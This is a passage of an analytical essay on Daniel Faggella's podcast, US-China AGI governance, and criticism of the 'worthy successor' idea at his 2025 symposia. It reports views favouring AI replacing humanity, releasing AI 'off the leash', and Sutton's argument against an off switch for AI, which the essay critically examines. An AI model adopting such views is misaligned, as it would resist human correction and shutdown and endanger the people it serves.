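In 2025 Faggella started a separate series on relations between the United States and China. It is meant to explore ways to reach international cooperation on AGI without conflict or an arms race, according to the notes to its first episode, The Trajectory's *Avoiding an AI Race While Keeping America Strong*. The guest was Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Mike Brown, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, had already discussed the subject in an episode of the governance series, The Trajectory's *AI Cooperation and Competition Between the US and China*.

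All the guests in the five US-China episodes are North American, and three held senior defence posts or led military AI projects. Their interviews are better evidence of what Washington might accept than of what Beijing might. Xue's interview, from the other series, partly fills that gap.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the Canadian brothers who founded the consultancy Gladstone AI, talked about why distrust of China is such an obstacle. Distrust alone does not rule out a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other, so they inspected each other's missiles. But AI is harder to inspect than missiles. Inspectors could count advanced chips and look for large data centres by their power use, but the same chips can train a permitted model or a forbidden one. Inspectors would need to see what the chips were running to tell the difference, and this would expose commercial and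 military secrets.

In *Crucial Updates on the Evolving AGI Risk Landscape*, Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies risks to humanity's future, discussed technical changes that could make the task harder still. He talked about how companies deploy models, the limits of current training methods, and imitation learning, in which a model learns by copying human examples. A rule for large training runs is based on the assumption that training determines what a model can do. If developers can make a trained model much more capable by giving it more computing power when it runs, inspectors must also monitor its use.

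Joel Predd, an engineer at the research organisation RAND, told Faggella that leaders should treat AGI as technically credible but deeply uncertain. According to the notes to *Competitive and Cooperative Dynamics of AGI*, he also thinks progress is outpacing the capacity to govern it. In a paper with Jim Mitre, he listed five problems that AGI could create for national security: decisive new weapons, shifts in the balance of power, amateurs able to make weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and general instability. The United States and China both have reason to cooperate against the amateurs and the uncontrolled systems, but each would like to be the first to have a decisive weapon. An agreement on the shared dangers would therefore be easier to reach than a limit on AGI as a whole, although the same model might produce both the danger and the weapon.

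Drew Cukor is a retired Marine colonel who led Project Maven, the Pentagon's early effort to use AI. He considers the adoption of AI a national security priority. A country could pursue this and still accept a limit on the most advanced systems, because it can gain a lot from using existing ones well. But the more its armed forces depend on AI, the less willing it will be to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

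Brad Carson, a former congressman and under secretary of the Army, emphasised responsibility, understanding and restraint in The Trajectory's *AGI Competition with Civility and Understanding* (2025). He thinks the stakes will rival those of nuclear deterrence. His approach depends least on verification, since a country can restrain itself and explain its intentions without inspecting anyone, but it is also the easiest to abandon. If the Harrises are right about trust, Carson's restraint would last only until one side suspected the other of cheating, and Russell's enforceable red lines would need inspections that neither country has much reason to welcome.

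The evidence can't yet settle the matter. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) says that the effect of AGI on US-Chinese rivalry has received comparatively little rigorous study, and calls its own method informed speculation. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the ambiguous period before AGI might be the most dangerous. During that period, neither government would know how close the other was to AGI, and checks would be most useful.

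### Faggella on coordination and slowing down

In *The International Governance of AI*, Faggella assumes that people always act in their own interest, that new technologies lead to arms races by default, and that a war in the age of AGI could end humanity. He thinks we may be able to slow evolution, including technological evolution, but not stop it.

He proposes a global governance structure with two tasks, which he calls steering and transparency. It would steer by keeping an up-to-date map of the futures humanity might move towards, with support from governments and the public. It would provide transparency by setting rules for developing AI and brain technology, and a global task force would detect stockpiling, aggression and foolhardy projects. He expects the rules to be vastly more complex than those against the spread of nuclear weapons.

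The transparency half is more practical, because rivals can inspect each other without agreeing on which futures are desirable. Steering requires some agreement on that, which Faggella says is probably impossible. He also has doubts about inspection, because AI is "just code" and might be impossible to govern openly, and he worries that the world might not unite without a war that could destroy it.

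He wrote the essay after Microsoft's first $1 billion investment in OpenAI, in 2019, and expected very powerful AI to arrive between about 2040 and 2060, which would have left decades to build institutions. The events of 2026 make that timetable look much too slow, which strengthens his case for coordination but leaves less time to achieve it.

Faggella does not call for a pause in the essay. On regulation, Sutner and Ajao report his view that there should be "the right amount of it", and in another essay he seeks a "Goldilocks zone" of AGI governance. Neither phrase specifies when a regulator should stop a project. He has at least raised the subject with his business audience, interviewing Russell on The AI in Business Podcast in September 2025 about the risks of AGI and companies' incentives (*Human Compatible AI and AGI Risks*, 2025).

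### Wanting a successor and a slower race

Someone who wants a successor can have a good reason to slow down. If a worthy successor would flourish for a billion years, a century's delay would lose one ten-millionth of that time. If the delay raised the chance of getting a worthy successor by just one percentage point, the gain would be at least 100,000 times the loss. Researchers could use the century to learn which machines are conscious, for example. This calculation assumes the pause itself is safe, and a permanent dictatorship or a nuclear war during the century could easily cancel the gain.

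Faggella's definition of worthiness weakens his case for the slower route. He concedes in the governance essay that uncontrolled development, and the conflict it caused, might produce an AI much better able to survive, learn and populate the galaxy. He wants those qualities in a successor, so a race could be the better route to a capable and durable one. He also says it is impossible to tell which paths would lead to more suffering. To prefer the slower route, he has to give more weight to consciousness, moral value and the people alive now than to capability.

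His allies also want to slow down for a different purpose than his. Editors at Fudan University in Shanghai, introducing a report on AGI, see a limited but meaningful basis for cooperation between the United States and China. The report mainly aims to preserve humanity's ability to direct its own future. Faggella can support a treaty with that aim as long as he thinks no machine is ready to succeed humanity. Once he thought one was, he would want the inspectors to allow it, and the governments that had hired them to keep humanity in charge would have good reason to refuse.

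## The 2025 symposia and the criticism of successionism (2025 to 2026)

In 2025, Faggella held two invitation-only symposia on the worthy successor, in San Francisco in June and in New York in September. Journalists covered both, and outside critics were harsher about the idea than most of his podcast guests had been.

### San Francisco, June 2025

Faggella held the first symposium in a $30 million mansion. Tangermann's *Top AI Researchers Meet to Discuss What Comes After Humanity* quotes him explaining why. He said the big laboratories know that AGI is likely to end humanity, but their incentives don't permit them to talk about it. On LinkedIn, he wrote that his guests included founders of AI companies valued at $100 million to $5 billion and "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI". Because this is Faggella's description of his own event, it is better evidence of whom he wanted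 to reach than of who came.

Speakers argued that AI could seek out deeper, universal values that humanity has never known. They also argued that developers should teach machines to pursue "the good", because otherwise people risk enslaving something that can suffer. These aims are hard to combine, because people can teach only the good they already know, and the undiscovered values would have to come from the machine. Developers could teach it to inquire and leave the results open, but they would still have to decide which results were discoveries and which were malfunctions. The worry about enslavement is also a reason not to build such a machine until somebody can tell whether it would suffer.

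Faggella drew on Spinoza and Nietzsche and urged people to look for value that nobody has yet discovered. He described the group as, if anything, "an advocacy group for the slowing down of AI progress", so that the world could make sure it was going in the right direction. This is consistent with his writing on governance, but odd given a guest list full of founders, most of whom stand to gain from faster progress.

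Tangermann thought the vision largely fantastical because the language models of the time hallucinated and failed at basic tasks. He cited a paper in which Apple researchers found that reasoning models suffered "a complete accuracy collapse" on sufficiently complex problems. Progress since then has made this objection outdated, and the symposium's assumption that AGI was coming looks much more reasonable in late 2026 than it did in June 2025. Even if that assumption is right, it does not show that anyone should want a successor.

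### New York, September 2025

The journalist Sigal Samuel attended the second symposium, held at the New York Academy of Sciences, and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Attendees came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that directly shape the US government's AI policy. Samuel had to agree to name only the keynote speakers when she quoted anyone. The rule probably made the other attendees franker, but readers can't tell how senior they were or ask them what they meant.

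In his talk, Faggella said that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame, and humanity to the torch that carries it for now. If AI could spread the flame much further, and create bliss and moral value that people can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't people let it? The audience applauded loudly.

Someone could agree with everything Faggella said about the flame and still want humanity to continue beside its successor, because lighting a second torch doesn't put out the first. To argue that people should make way, he also has to claim that they would obstruct the successor or use up resources that it could use better.

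Brad Carson, the former congressman who had called for restraint on the podcast, disagreed from the stage. He wanted AI to be a tool that lets people flourish, which puts him in the "progression" column of Faggella's grid. Faggella called him brave and told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Samuel likewise expects most people would find the group's answers repugnant.

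Afterwards, Faggella and a couple of dozen others went for drinks on a hotel balcony. Samuel found that some were transhumanists who hoped for much longer lives, better minds and eventually uploading, while others wanted humanity to produce descendants that would leave it behind. A biologist proposed that AI should work out how best to merge with people, who should then "take it off the leash" and let it direct its own evolution and theirs. He expected only a select group of humans to survive. A researcher from a major AI company did not mind if nobody survived, because AI had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on in some sense.

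The researcher's reason is a bad one by Faggella's own standard, because a library also preserves human writing and nobody thinks a library is conscious. The biologist would give up control when a mistake would be hardest to correct, which is hard to reconcile with slowing down to check the direction. It would be unfair to blame Faggella for what his guests said over drinks, but an AI researcher who is untroubled by human extinction may have more influence over what gets built than he does, and may not share his conditions.

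### Value to whom?

Samuel's main objection in Vox is that there is no cosmic vantage point from which one species is more valuable than another. She writes that value is "always value to someone" and that "we're valuable to us". If so, people have no reason to make way for something just because it is said to be worth more.

Faggella's requirement that a successor be conscious easily meets this objection, because there would be someone for whom its life was good. The objection is stronger against "potentia", because he values a mind's continued development even where it makes nobody happier. On Samuel's view, Faggella would have to say who benefits from the extra development, and there may be nobody who does.

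Her principle also protects humanity less than it seems to. A conscious successor would be valuable to itself, just as people are to themselves, so each side would have a reason to defend its own future and neither would have a reason to yield. The principle does rule out a *duty* to step aside, because such a duty would need a standpoint that binds both sides. But Faggella's more modest position, that succession is likely and people should try to get a good one, doesn't depend on that duty, so Samuel's objection mostly doesn't apply to it.

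Other critics complain that potentia is too abstract. Simple measures of value tend to give absurd results when maximized. If value were measured by complexity, for instance, the best universe might be random noise, because no short description could capture it. Potentia has no formula, so nobody can show whether it has the same problem.

In a related argument, somebody lists everything they love about a forest, such as the greenness and the birds, and then receives a plastic forest with more of each. They would feel cheated, and people might feel the same about a successor with "more" of whatever makes human life good. The obvious reply is that plastic trees are worse trees and that a truly better forest is possible. For example, most people would be glad to have back the giant chestnuts that grew across the eastern United States until a fungus all but destroyed them. But people who already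 loved forests would judge that improvement and could reverse it if they turned out to be wrong, whereas nobody could count on reversing a handover to a successor.

### The "cheerful apocalyptics"

Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* describes a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay in which the writer David A. Price gave the wider group another name, "cheerful apocalyptics". Price had been used to two camps, people who thought alignment was no problem and people who wanted to stop before AI killed everyone. Then he met a third type, who asked what would be so bad about AI taking over. He quoted both Sutton and Faggella.

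Sutton asked Price whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Most parents wouldn't, but they live in a society with courts and prisons, and no child grows up able to overpower everyone else. People who want an off switch for AI want it to do the job that courts do for humans. Sutton also said he thought it would be OK for humanity to go if it really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. He did not say how anyone would find out whether it was.

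Faggella told Price, with an expletive, that "the eternal locus of all moral value" would not be "opposable thumbs". In New York, he similarly contrasted tying morality forever to "23 chromosomes" with asking "the cosmic questions". These remarks argue against the view that only *Homo sapiens* could ever matter. But Samuel doesn't think the species will stay as it is, and Carson's wish for AI to remain a tool doesn't depend on human anatomy. A person can believe that a machine might one day matter morally and still want humans to survive and run their own affairs.

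Price's label fits Faggella only partly. In Landymore's summary, the philosophy's followers would release advanced artificial life whatever the consequences, whereas Faggella would first want to know whether it was worthy. His tone and his readiness to see humanity fade out fit the label better.

Landymore himself objects that the group treats humanity as an expendable stepping stone, yet gives that stepping stone an important cosmic role. This is not a contradiction, since things often matter because of what they lead to. His follow-up question, why any of it should be a cosmic imperative, is harder to answer. He also compares the debate to arguing about how a favourite science-fiction world works, and he thinks it diverts attention from AI's present harms, such as surveillance and damage to its users' mental health. People could reasonably give those harms priority, but the comparison with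 science fiction gets weaker as AI advances.

### How influential is the view?

Samuel calls successionism highly influential. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley, told Price that its believers are few but "positioned in stations of great influence". Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, a polemic against the wider view, instead calls the idea of replacing people with separate AIs "wildly popular" in Silicon Valley. It also relies on Lanier, who told Vox that he meets many people in AI who think it would be good to wipe out humanity. These claims are impressions, and much of the evidence for them comes from Lanier's conversations.

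Most of Samuel's evidence of political power concerns effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022. Verdon calls it a "meta-religion" and wants advanced AI as fast as possible, even at humanity's expense. The investor Marc Andreessen has listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints". Garry Tan, head of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Verdon in a post that "you cannot outaccelerate me". Samuel connects this circle to the Trump administration and to plans for "network states", new territories that companies would run outside the control of democratic governments.

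This shows that powerful people like e/acc, but it doesn't show that they want humanity replaced. An investor may put the slogan in his profile because he dislikes regulation, and Altman's post reads like banter. Samuel lists Peter Thiel as a supporter of corporate territories, but Tech Policy Press finds no sign that he endorses replacing people with autonomous AIs. She describes Elon Musk as a would-be founder of space colonies, but he opposed Google co-founder Larry Page in 2015, when Page accused him of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over.

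The political charge fits Faggella even less, since he wants to slow down. He is more open to criticism for holding a private event where people who build AI and people who help write the rules for it discussed whether humanity should continue. The public, whose future they were discussing, couldn't attend and can't find out who said what.

The podcast does not appear to have a mass following. Around June 2026, The Trajectory averaged 4.4 stars out of five from 29 ratings. One reviewer praised Faggella's research and his knowledgeable guests, another complained about the sound, and a third wanted him to let guests talk. Few listeners rate any podcast, so 29 ratings are weak evidence of how many people listen. Any influence Faggella has probably comes from the people he can bring to his events or onto the show.

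### A humanism that allows change

Samuel thinks critics need a positive vision of their own. She finds the usual humanist answer inadequate. Her example is Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which calls on people "to remain profoundly human". Under this kind of humanism, she says, people would use technology to cure disease but not to augment the species. She points out that humans have always changed; farming, for example, altered their diet, which reshaped their jaws. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls the older humanism "the naive version of humanism". The new version would help people decide which changes to accept and which to refuse.

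Samuel and Faggella are closer here than her headline suggests. Both think it futile to preserve the species exactly as it is, and both want people to discuss what should come next. They differ most over whether the result has to be good for the people who bring it about. Samuel could accept humans changing themselves by choice over a million years into minds that nobody today would call human, but she would have to reject an identical mind that took power against people's wishes. The two minds would be equally worthy under Faggella's definition, which covers only what the successor is like.

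Tech Policy Press would object even to some of the voluntary changes. It uses the term "digital eugenics" both for uploading people and for replacing them with separate AIs. The comparison to eugenics fits the biologist on the balcony, who expected a select few to go on. It fits Faggella less well, because his "worthy successor" would not favour one group of humans over another.

The essay also argues that uploading can't work, because if a computer could hold a copy of you, you could be in two places at once, which makes no sense. This is a good reason to think that the copy would be somebody else, but it doesn't show that the copy would lack a mind. The argument therefore counts against the transhumanist hope of living on in a computer, and against Faggella's own faint hope of being uploaded. It doesn't count against the idea of a worthy successor, which doesn't require any particular human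 to survive.

### Faith and motives

Samuel later discussed her article with Sean Illing on Vox's podcast The Gray Area. They talked about how successionism draws on old religious ideas of salvation and transcendence, and why worshipping AI is dangerous. Verdon invites the comparison when he speaks of "having faith" in the universe's drive towards intelligence. But an idea can have religious roots and still be right, as many people would say of the equal worth of all human beings. Religions also usually promise their believers salvation, whereas Faggella promises people very little, so wishful thinking explains the transhumanists' hopes better than it explains his.

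Other critics of the wider view explain its appeal by the psychology of people who build AI. On this account, these people know the arguments that AI could escape human control, work on it anyway, and want to think well of themselves. If they believe that replacing humanity is good, the conflict disappears, and they can even see themselves as heroes. The researcher on the balcony fits this account well. Faggella doesn't build models, though his company has earned money from firms that sell AI.

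Such motives are real, as Bengio's account of his long resistance to acknowledging the risks suggests, but they don't determine whether a belief is true. A sceptic could equally say that people who warn of catastrophe enjoy feeling that they know a terrible secret.

Some defenders of succession argue from survival rather than comfort. Humanity may destroy itself with or without AI, perhaps through an engineered disease. A very capable AI would probably be better at protecting itself, so building one makes it more likely that *some* intelligence survives. This argument works only if AI doesn't itself make the disease easier to engineer. By Faggella's standard, the AI would also have to be conscious to keep the flame going. And the argument supports building AI as a backup, which gives people no reason to make way for it while they are still alive and well.

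### The podcast after the symposia

Faggella did not drop the idea in response to the criticism. In *Michael Johnson*, his notes to an interview with a philosopher of consciousness, he says the podcast is about "how we should define and create a worthy successor". This goes further than a sympathetic reading of the podcast, in which Faggella is questioning whether humans must always be in charge without assuming that AI should take over. Critics are therefore right that he treats a successor as something to make, even if they sometimes overlook his conditions.

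He has since started a series called "Stewarding the Flame", about what living things have that non-living things lack. By 25 September 2026, the series had seven episodes and The Trajectory had 69. Several recent guests have made the thesis harder to defend. In August, the complexity theorist Stuart Kauffman argued that living things build themselves out of matter, while computers only move symbols around. If he is right, no program running on a computer has the self-making quality that Faggella requires. A week later, Connor Glass, who runs a company that makes implants, argued that AI already meets his definition of life. In September, Pearce called a digital mind an oxymoron. He thinks animal nervous systems are special because of "phenomenal binding", the joining of many separate signals into a single experience.

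Eörs Szathmáry, who developed the theory of major transitions in evolution with the late John Maynard Smith, raised a different problem. Their theory explains how life has repeatedly reorganised itself at higher levels of complexity. According to the notes to his episode, he believes the real danger of advanced AI is "evolvability", rather than superintelligence or consciousness. Evolvability is very close to the trait Faggella prizes in a successor, but it means that a mind that was worthy when people checked it might evolve into one that wasn't.

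David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, recently left Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where he led work on AI with mathematical guarantees of safety. In August, he told Faggella that a worthy successor needs wisdom rather than intelligence, sentience or survival. He defines wisdom as grasping facts about what ought to be, much as knowledge is grasping facts about what is. If such facts exist, as moral realists believe, they would provide the standpoint that Samuel says is missing.

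Dalrymple and Faggella also discussed whether a "dignified retirement" for humanity is a legitimate moral option. People would give up control of the future without dying out, though successionists often treat the two as one. This would remove the most frightening part of succession, but retired people would depend on the successor's goodwill for as long as they survived, and they could not take back control if it changed its mind. Dalrymple resisted choosing a single role for everyone, whether "steward of the flame" or "ward of the cosmos".
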